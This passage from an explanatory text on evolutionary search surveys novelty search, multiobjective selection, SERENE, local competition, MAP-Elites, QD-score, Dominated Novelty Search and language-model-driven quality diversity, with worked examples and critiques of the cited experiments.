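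In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Conti, Madhavan and colleagues let the program adjust the weight. They also wanted to know whether novelty search would work with much larger neural networks than earlier studies had used.

They started with an evolution strategy, a method that gradually improves one network. In each generation, the program makes many copies of the network and adds small random changes to the connection weights in each. It tests the copies and then moves the original network toward the changes that scored well:

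θ ← θ + (α / nσ) · Σ Fᵢ εᵢ, summed over i = 1 to n

Here θ is the list of connection weights, εᵢ is the random change in copy i, and Fᵢ is that copy's score. The number of copies is n, the size of the changes is σ, and α controls how far the network moves. In the ordinary method, which Conti and colleagues call ES, F is the task score. They compared it with three alternatives:

| Method | Score used for F |
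|---|---|
| NS-ES | Novelty alone |
| NSR-ES | The average of task score and novelty |
| NSRA-ES | A blend whose weight changes during the run |

NSR-ES converts the task and novelty scores to ranks before averaging them, so an outlier can't shrink the differences between the other candidates. NSRA-ES starts with all the weight on the task score. It shifts weight to novelty if performance stops improving, and shifts it back when performance rises again. In the walking experiments, NSR-ES, NSRA-ES and the novelty-only NS-ES each kept five networks with a shared archive and were more likely to update the more novel ones.

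In the first experiment, a simulated humanoid had to learn to walk, and its descriptor was its final position. ES scored higher than NS-ES and NSR-ES, though even novelty alone consistently produced walking. NSRA-ES did about as well as ES, so being able to shift toward novelty didn't measurably lower its score. Conti and colleagues then put a small enclosure, open on the near side, in front of the starting point and rewarded distance travelled in that direction. With ES, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and got stuck in all ten runs. NS-ES avoided the trap but made slow progress, and NSR-ES did better than both. NSRA-ES scored highest, although its humanoid also walked into the trap at first. The algorithm gave more weight to novelty until the humanoid escaped, then shifted weight back to distance.

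The team also tested the methods on 12 Atari video games, with five runs per game. The descriptor was the complete contents of the game's memory at every time step, 128 numbers each time. These are the median scores on five of the games:

| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
| Q*bert | 1,075 | 1,234 | 1,400 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |
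| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ES seemed to get stuck early in five of the 12 games, and NSR-ES beat it in all five. In the other seven, NSR-ES did worse in six and tied in one, where both scored 0. Novelty therefore helped when the task score was misleading and usually lowered the score otherwise. NSRA-ES did better than ES in eight games.

Deception can still be a problem if the weight changes too slowly, as happened in Seaquest. The player controls a submarine that has to surface for air. ES learned to stay at the bottom shooting fish until the air ran out, because surfacing means giving up points for a while. NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs. NSRA-ES got stuck in the same way as ES because it began with the task score alone and could change the weight by only 0.05 every 50 generations. After 200 generations, novelty could make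 up at most 20% of the total. When Conti and colleagues let the weight change every ten generations, NSRA-ES got past this behaviour and did about as well as NSR-ES. The designer doesn't have to choose w when the weight is adaptive, but still has to choose how quickly it changes.

Researchers still use this adaptive weight. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, from 2026, describes a method that searches on several related tasks at once. Offspring from one task can move to another, and the method pushes new candidates away from genomes that any of the searches has recently explored. When the tasks have scores, it uses the linear blend and adjusts w for each task as NSRA-ES does. The push is meant to be stronger when novelty has more weight, but the published formula multiplies the push by w. If w means the same thing there as in the blend, the push would be strongest when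 the task score dominates.

The researchers tested this method on two pairs of simulated robot tasks, one with a hopping robot under Earth-like and Moon-like gravity and the other with a two-legged walker on normal and slippery ground. Over ten runs, the new method improved fastest on three of the four tasks, ahead of NSRA-ES run separately on each. On the fourth, it came slightly behind a version of itself that moved offspring between tasks at a fixed rate. Sharing discoveries probably accounts for much of the gain, because NSRA-ES also used the adaptive blend. Deception could return as it did in Seaquest, and also through the transfers, since the new method favours those that raise the task score.

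### Treating novelty as a second objective

Another approach treats task score and novelty as separate objectives, so no weight is needed. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. Non-dominated selection favours candidates that no other candidate dominates. None of the three robots in the table of blends dominates another, because those with higher task scores have lower novelty scores, so all three can survive. The corridor robot would dominate a robot with a task score of 170 and a novelty score of 11, because it is better on both measures.

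Non-dominated selection can keep candidates that a linear blend would never choose. Suppose three robots have rescaled task and novelty scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Whatever the weight, the third robot's blended score is 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. But neither of the others dominates the third robot, so non-dominated selection can keep it.

NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002, is a widely used algorithm of this kind. It pools parents and offspring and puts the non-dominated candidates in a first group, or front. It then finds the non-dominated candidates among the rest for the next front, and repeats. It fills the new population with whole fronts in order until one doesn't fit. From that front, it keeps the candidates whose scores are farthest from those of their neighbours.

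*Novelty-based Multiobjectivization* (Mouret, 2011) compares several pairs of objectives on a maze task. Pairing novelty with the task score was better than novelty alone at fine-tuning the robots' behaviour, and it needed a comparable number of iterations. This makes sense because a robot near the goal usually has no wall left to get past, so the task score is no longer misleading. Gomes and colleagues describe the overall improvement over novelty search as marginal.

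Non-dominated selection alone doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. evolution.ml's *How Composite Novelty Searches the Space of Useful Trade-offs Comprehensively* gives an example in which NSGA-II, without a reward for novelty, got stuck because its candidates had varied scores but formed two dense clusters in the behaviour space. Making novelty one of the objectives helps, but NSGA-II still spaces candidates by their scores, so it can't distinguish two robots in different corridors if their task and novelty scores match.

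Deception can also return when novelty and reward are separate objectives. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* tests NSGA-II on robots that earn a reward only inside a few small areas. NSGA-II always found at least one of these areas but then concentrated on it and seldom made much progress in the harder ones. In a task with a 20-jointed arm, it explored less of the behaviour space than random search did. The paper suggests that once a robot finds a reward, increasing that reward is easier than becoming more novel. A robot with any reward also dominates every unrewarded robot that is no more novel, so selection can discard robots that are on their way to another reward area.

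### Taking turns between exploration and improvement

To prevent this, the researchers built SERENE (2021), which alternates between novelty search and improving rewards. It uses emitters, small evolutionary algorithms that each start near a promising candidate and search for higher rewards nearby.

SERENE divides its evaluations into equal blocks. It spends the first on novelty search, ignoring rewards except to keep a list of the candidates that earned one. If the list is empty, the next block goes to novelty search as well, so on a task where it finds no reward, SERENE behaves exactly like novelty search. Otherwise, the next block goes to emitters, in two steps:

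1. For a third of the block, the program starts emitters from the most novel rewarded candidates. It runs each for a few generations and keeps those whose average reward has risen.
2. For the rest of the block, it chooses among the surviving emitters by non-dominated selection on improvement and novelty. The chosen emitter runs until it stops improving or the block ends.

The program then returns to novelty search. Some of the new behaviours that emitters find also enter the archive, so that novelty search doesn't rediscover them.

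The tests used the 20-jointed arm, an arm that pushed a ball, a wheeled robot in the hard maze and a four-legged robot in another maze. Each had two or three goal areas, and the reward rose steadily from 0 at the edge of an area to 1 at its centre. Over 15 runs per task, SERENE explored about as much of the behaviour space as novelty search, even though it used many of its evaluations for emitters. In the easiest area of each task, it came close to the maximum reward within 100,000 evaluations, but the harder areas took longer.

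Emitters work less well when the search also relies on them to explore. CMA-ME, the algorithm that introduced them, uses them for both purposes. In the SERENE experiments, it explored less than MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate in each region of the behaviour space and has no emitters. The 2026 multitask study ran both algorithms ten times on each of six maze tasks. CMA-ME found a route to the goal in 6 of its 60 runs and MAP-Elites in 7, compared with 30 for ordinary novelty search and 59 for the multitask version. The emitters can't be the only reason for CMA-ME's poor result, because MAP-Elites did almost as badly without them.

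In SERENE, a misleading reward can trap an emitter without trapping the whole search. If every robot earned a reward for being close to the goal, the program would start emitters in dead ends, where they would waste evaluations, but novelty search would continue in the next block. The problem is more serious when an emitter has to accept lower rewards before reaching higher ones. The program discards emitters that don't improve in their first few generations, and those it keeps still favour the highest rewards nearby. The SERENE experiments couldn't reveal this weakness, because within each goal area the reward always rose toward the centre.

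## Comparing quality only among similar agents

Treating novelty and the task score as separate objectives removes the need for a weight, but selection still compares every candidate's task score with every other candidate's. In the earlier maze example, a robot with a task score of 170 and a novelty score of 11 lost to the corridor robot, which had 180 and 12. That comparison did not account for where the two robots finished. If the losing robot was the leader in a second corridor to the goal, selection discarded a stepping stone because a robot elsewhere scored slightly higher on both objectives.

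Local competition avoids this by comparing a candidate's task score only with those of candidates that behave similarly. The best robot in the second corridor then gets full credit for leading there, however well robots elsewhere score. Quality diversity algorithms rely on this kind of comparison to collect many different types of good performers.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, proposed comparing the performance of simulated animals only with that of similar ones, because an animal's body limits its speed. A cheetah outruns an ant, but the ant may still walk well for its size. If all creatures compete on speed, the search uses most of its evaluations on whichever body plan is easiest to make fast.

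### Counting the neighbours a candidate beats

Novelty search with local competition needs little extra computation, because the program already finds each candidate's k nearest neighbours to work out its novelty score. It now also counts how many of those neighbours have a lower task score:

c(i) = number of neighbours j with f(j) < f(i)

Here f is the task score, and the count c(i) ranges from 0 to k. The program then applies non-dominated selection to the count and the novelty score.

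Suppose seven walking creatures differ only in height, the task score is the distance each one walks, and k = 2.

| Creature | Height (m) | Distance walked (m) | Novelty score | Neighbours beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 20 | 0.20 | 2 |
| B | 0.60 | 16 | 0.15 | 1 |
| C | 0.80 | 14 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 1.15 | 10 | 0.35 | 1 |
| E | 1.50 | 5 | 0.20 | 2 |
| F | 1.60 | 3 | 0.15 | 1 |
| G | 1.80 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |

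If there is room for three survivors and the objectives are distance and novelty, A, C and D survive, and the three tallest creatures disappear. E, the best of them, loses to A, which is just as novel and walks four times as far. If the objectives are the count and novelty, A, D and E survive. E walks only 5 metres, but it beats both creatures most like it, and its offspring can improve the tall body plan.

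The count ignores how far a creature outperforms its neighbours, and a mediocre creature can get a full count if its neighbours are bad enough. Comparing quality within a neighbourhood can also mislead the search. C might be one mutation away from an excellent gait but still lose to both A and B.

### The virtual creatures

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated creatures made of jointed parts. Each creature's genome describes its body and the neural network that moves it. In earlier systems of this kind, a run usually ended with all the creatures sharing one body plan. The descriptor was a creature's height, mass and number of active joints, so its neighbours were creatures with similar bodies. The task score rewarded distance travelled. They ran four versions 15 times each, with 1,000 creatures, 500 generations and k = 15. One version selected for distance, one for novelty, one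 for both, and one for novelty and the local count.

Combining novelty with plain distance produced the creatures that travelled farthest. Local competition did about as well on this measure as distance alone, and its final populations covered as wide a range of bodies as those of novelty alone. In typical runs with novelty alone, none of the creatures could move effectively, because novelty rewards new bodies regardless of how well they move.

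To measure quality across body types, Lehman and Stanley divided the range of bodies into equal bins and compared the best creature in each bin with the best that any run had produced there. Local competition scored highest. Its typical run ended with worm-like, one-legged and four-legged creatures all moving in the same population, while typical runs that rewarded plain distance, with or without novelty, settled on one body plan. The comparison used logarithms, which raised the relative scores of weak creatures. For example, a creature that scored 10 in a bin with a record of 100 would count as half as good as the record.

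All four versions of the experiment also had an extra objective that favoured genomes with an unusual number of body parts, to protect new parts while creatures evolved ways to use them. In the local version, this objective too compared only creatures with similar bodies, so some of the variety could have come from that change.

### One winner in each cell

A candidate's nearest neighbours may be nothing like it early in a run, when the search has found few behaviours. The number of neighbours each candidate beats also feeds into a population-wide ranking, so a candidate that beats eight of its 15 neighbours can lose to one elsewhere that beats 12. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) raised both problems and proposed a simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites).

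MAP-Elites divides the behaviour space into fixed cells and keeps at most one candidate in each. Someone designing a fast robot might describe it by height and weight and divide each into ten ranges, which gives 100 cells. The program places some random candidates in their cells and then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a varied copy of the candidate there.
2. It runs the copy to find its task score and its descriptor.
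3. It looks up the cell that matches the descriptor. The copy takes the cell if the cell is empty or if the copy outscores the occupant. Otherwise the program discards it.

In the maze, with final position as the descriptor, the dead-end robot that scored 260 and the corridor robot that scored 180 are in different cells, so they never compete. Each is equally likely to become a parent. The program doesn't calculate a novelty score, but it keeps any candidate that lands in an empty cell, whatever its task score. The stored candidates are both the archive and the population, so every cell the search has reached keeps a candidate that can become a parent.

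Mouret and Clune compared the algorithms on small neural networks that had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The descriptor measured each network's connection cost and how far the network divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs each, MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better networks for them than novelty search with local competition, random sampling, or an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected on the task score. Its best network also beat the ordinary algorithm's best, probably because the task is deceptive.

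They then traced the ancestry of four stored networks. Parents were usually fairly close to their offspring on the map, but over many generations the lineages passed through distant regions. This is what one would expect if candidates kept for one kind of behaviour serve as stepping stones to another, although a lineage can pass through a region without having depended on it.

The comparison between algorithms is less reliable. Mouret and Clune described their results as preliminary and planned to redo all the experiments. They also couldn't explain why random sampling filled more cells than novelty search with local competition. The settings for novelty search with local competition may not have suited the problem.

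### Fixed grids, growing archives and how to score them

Researchers have to set the limits of a grid before the run starts, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the descriptor. Dividing each number in the descriptor into ten ranges gives 100 cells for two numbers and a million for six. Some cells may be impossible to fill, such as those for physically impossible combinations of height and weight. The borders are also arbitrary. Two nearly identical candidates on either side of a border both survive, while two less similar ones in opposite corners of a cell have to compete.

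A growing archive uses a set distance between candidates instead of cells. A new candidate enters if it is farther than this distance from every stored candidate. If it is closer to one of them, it can enter only by replacing that candidate, and in a common version it must beat that candidate on both task score and novelty. The archive takes the shape of whatever behaviours the search finds, but someone has to choose the distance. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best distance varies considerably between tasks and is hard to tune.

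Two measures are common for comparing the results. Coverage is the share of fillable cells that a run has filled. Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015), in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, introduced a benchmark whose measure, the QD-score, also takes quality into account:

QD-score = Σ Qᵢ, summed over all cells

Qᵢ is the highest task score found in cell i, or 0 if the cell is empty. A run that fills ten cells with candidates scoring 50 and a run that fills five cells with candidates scoring 100 both total 500, so it helps to report coverage as well. To score an algorithm that has no grid, researchers place its candidates on one after the run.

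Neither measure shows whether a search can solve a hard task. Many mediocre candidates can add up to a higher score than a few excellent ones. Feiden and Garcke (2023) found that the QD-score poorly predicted which versions of an algorithm would solve a maze. In their study, MAP-Elites handled deceptive rewards well, though a distance-based archive combined with simulated extinctions could do even better.

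### When the descriptor has nothing to do with the task

In the maze, final position is a helpful descriptor because a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the goal. Pugh and colleagues call such a descriptor aligned with quality. But people often want kinds of variety that don't lead to better performance. For example, someone may want walkers with different numbers of legs, even though changing the number of legs doesn't teach a robot to walk.

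In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) tested whether local competition can make up for an unaligned descriptor. They divided each trial into five equal parts and recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible patterns. The aim was to find the best robot for every pattern. They ran each of 15 methods 20 times on each of three mazes. The methods used this record of directions, the robot's final position, or both as their descriptor. For every method, the QD-score counted patterns of directions.

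Directions worked well on the easiest maze. Most runs of MAP-Elites scored more than 950,000, out of a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. But three scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, even though they had filled every cell. Many of their cells held robots that drove around inside the main dead end, turning in the required directions without getting out.

The other two mazes had four routes to the goal, with several dead ends and too little time to recover from entering one. In these mazes, every method that used only directions made significantly less progress than plain selection on the task score. On the hardest maze, only one of these methods found any solutions, with two in 20 runs. All the methods that used final position, alone or with directions, made significantly more progress than selection on the task score.

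This happens because the descriptor determines which robots compete with each other. The dead-end robot and the corridor robot end in different positions, but they may have faced the same directions at the same times. If so, they share a cell, and the dead-end robot wins. The corridor robot, which was the stepping stone, is discarded, so the search is deceived again, this time within cells.

On the hardest maze, methods that used only final position got a higher QD-score than methods that used only directions, even though the score measured variety in directions. The search had to be able to produce good robots before it could collect good robots of every kind.

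Pugh and colleagues addressed this by using both descriptors at once. Their most successful version had three objectives: novelty in final position, novelty in directions, and a local count among robots with similar directions. It was among the best methods on all three mazes. On the hardest maze, it tied with a version of local competition that used only final position, but it reached high scores sooner.

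They also loosened the one-winner rule in MAP-Elites by adding a second place to each cell. A newcomer that scored lower than the occupant had a 30% chance of taking this second place. With final position as the descriptor, this version made significantly more progress than ordinary MAP-Elites on both harder mazes. This suggests that keeping only the best candidate in each cell discards some useful ones, even with a good descriptor.

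### Adding surprise to local competition

Local competition doesn't depend on novelty, so Gravina and colleagues tried it with surprise in their 2018 study. They tested four combinations and novelty search alone on 60 mazes, with 50 runs per maze and up to 150,000 evaluations per run. These mazes were different from the 60 they had used to compare surprise search and novelty search. They generated more than 800 mazes and kept only those where objective-based search failed in all 50 trial runs and novelty search with local competition succeeded at least once.

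| Method | Objectives | Runs solved, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Novelty | 149 |
| Surprise with local competition | Surprise, local count | 344 |
| Novelty with local competition | Novelty, local count | 400 |
| Three separate objectives | Novelty, surprise, local count | 405 |
| Blend with local competition | Weighted sum of novelty and surprise, local count | 451 |

Local competition raised novelty search's success rate from 5% to 13%. The choice of mazes exaggerates this gap, because a maze was included only if novelty search with local competition could solve it, whether or not novelty search alone could. In 20 of the mazes, novelty search with local competition had succeeded in only one of its 50 trial runs, so luck helped decide which mazes were included. The mazes were also chosen so that objective-based search failed completely, so its failure doesn't show how often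 that method fails in general.

The blend did better still, at 15%, and needed significantly fewer evaluations on average than any other method. The choice of mazes favoured novelty with local competition, so it can't explain the blend's lead over that method. But the tuning may have helped the blend, because Gravina and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for it and only four for novelty with local competition. They chose the settings on the ten easiest mazes, which had accounted for more than 60% of the successes in the trial runs, and then included those mazes in the final comparison.

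Surprise with local competition did worse than novelty with local competition, although surprise alone had beaten novelty alone on the ten easiest mazes. Gravina and colleagues suspect that surprise search returns to earlier areas too readily, and that rewarding agents for beating their neighbours then keeps it there. The blend of novelty and surprise gave novelty a weight of 0.7, so the search returned to old areas less often.

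Performance dropped when Gravina and colleagues added an archive to surprise with local competition, probably partly because of how that version calculated surprise. The score depended on the nearest archived behaviours as well as the nearest predictions. Suppose the population has moved from one junction to the next and the program predicts that it will keep going. A robot that returns to the first junction is far from every prediction, so it would normally get a high surprise score. But if the archive already holds a robot from that junction, the returning robot is at distance 0 from a stored point, which lowers its score.

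Keeping novelty and surprise as separate objectives brought almost no gain over novelty with local competition. With three objectives, fewer candidates are dominated, meaning worse than some rival on all three, so selection has less basis for choosing between candidates.

### Local competition as a change to the score

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues showed that a quality diversity algorithm can work without special storage for grids, archives or counts. An ordinary genetic algorithm pools parents and offspring, ranks them by task score and keeps the top N. A quality diversity algorithm can do the same if it first changes the scores. To reproduce MAP-Elites, it keeps the task score of the best candidate in each cell and sets all other scores to minus infinity.

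They used this idea to design a new rule, Dominated Novelty Search:

s(i) = (1/k) Σ dist(i, j), summed over the k nearest candidates j with f(j) > f(i)

This score is calculated like the novelty score, except that only candidates with a higher task score count as neighbours. If fewer than k candidates have a higher task score, the program averages over all of them. If there are none, the candidate's score is infinite, so the best candidate always survives. A candidate can raise its score by performing better on the task, which leaves fewer candidates in the average, or by behaving less like those that remain.

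With k = 2, the seven creatures in the earlier example get these scores:

| Creature | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | ∞ | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

A, D and E survive, as they did with the local count, but a single ranking is now enough. B walks the second farthest but comes last because A, which walks the farthest, is almost the same height.

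Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran Dominated Novelty Search ten times on each of several simulated robot tasks. It got a significantly higher QD-score than MAP-Elites with a two-legged walker and with a four-legged robot among obstacles. In both tasks, some cells of the grid were impossible to fill. Without the obstacles, the four-legged robot could reach the whole square covered by the grid, and the two methods did about equally well. In a maze, where the descriptor listed positions along the robot's path, Dominated Novelty Search beat MAP-Elites at every descriptor length they tried. It also worked with learned descriptors, whose limits nobody knows in advance.

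The method doesn't need cells or distance thresholds, but someone still has to choose k. Ties could also be a problem, because candidates with equal task scores don't count against each other. If the task is pass or fail, every candidate that passes gets an infinite score, even if they all pass in the same way.

Because local competition can be written as a formula, a program can search for better ones. Faldor, Lange and Cully (2025), in *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, replaced the formula with a transformer, a neural network that can relate every candidate to every other. It takes in all the task scores and descriptors and gives each candidate a new score. An outer evolutionary search adjusts the network so that the resulting algorithm does well on 22 standard test functions. The learned rules matched or beat MAP-Elites and Dominated Novelty Search,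 and they also worked on robot tasks outside the training set. Even when the outer search rewarded only high task scores, the learned rules kept varied populations, which supports the view that variety helps to find good solutions.

### Language models that write the candidates

Mutation works poorly on computer programs, because most random changes to code break it. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model make the changes instead and used MAP-Elites to decide which programs to keep. The programs, called "warriors", play Core War, a 1984 game in which each tries to crash its opponents in a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells. Warriors can overwrite one another's instructions, and a small change to the code can reverse the result of a battle.

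The model receives a short manual for the programming language, an existing warrior, and an instruction to change the warrior in ways that might improve it. A simulator then runs the new warrior and measures its success and behaviour. The behaviour descriptor records how many processes the warrior starts and how much of the memory it covers. The simulator's measurements, not the model, therefore determine which warriors count as good or different. In each round, the system evolves a warrior to beat the winners of all previous rounds.

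After a single round, the evolved warriors collectively defeated or matched 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but any one of them defeated only about 28%. With more rounds, individual warriors did better against human-written opponents they had not faced before, and separate runs produced warriors that behaved increasingly alike. MAP-Elites kept variety within a round, but the growing list of opponents seems to have favoured one general-purpose strategy. Kumar and colleagues report that preserving variety helped the search, which they had expected because writing programs is a highly deceptive problem.

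Local competition has less effect when candidates take a lot of computation to test. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model designs the observations and rewards for training another program. The system uses a MAP-Elites grid based on the number of observations and the complexity of the reward code. Each run tests only 30 designs and typically fills 15 to 20 cells, so each filled cell receives two designs or fewer on average, and few designs have to outscore another to keep their place. The system also favours high-scoring designs when it picks parents from the whole grid, which brings back some of the population-wide competition that MAP-Elites avoids.

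### What still depends on the descriptor

All of these methods use the descriptor to decide which candidates compete. In Core War, two warriors that start the same number of processes and cover the same amount of memory compete for one cell, even if one overwrites memory blindly and the other searches for its opponent first. Dominated Novelty Search has no cells, but it would treat their behaviour as identical, and the weaker warrior would lose most or all of its score. A learned rule cannot distinguish their strategies either, because it receives only descriptors and task scores.

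Language models can suggest descriptors as well as candidates. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) describes a system that prompts a model for descriptors for object-handling robots. It keeps a separate grid for each descriptor, much as Pugh and colleagues used two descriptors in their mazes. This is an easy way to get descriptors that seem relevant, but it is harder to get one that both drives exploration and produces variety useful for the task.

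Pugh and colleagues suggest testing a descriptor by running plain novelty search with it and checking whether the search makes progress on the task. This test would have exposed the problem with directions in the harder mazes. However, each descriptor requires a full run of the search, and one that fails may still describe the kind of variety the designer wants. In that case, they recommend keeping it and adding an aligned descriptor to guide the search.
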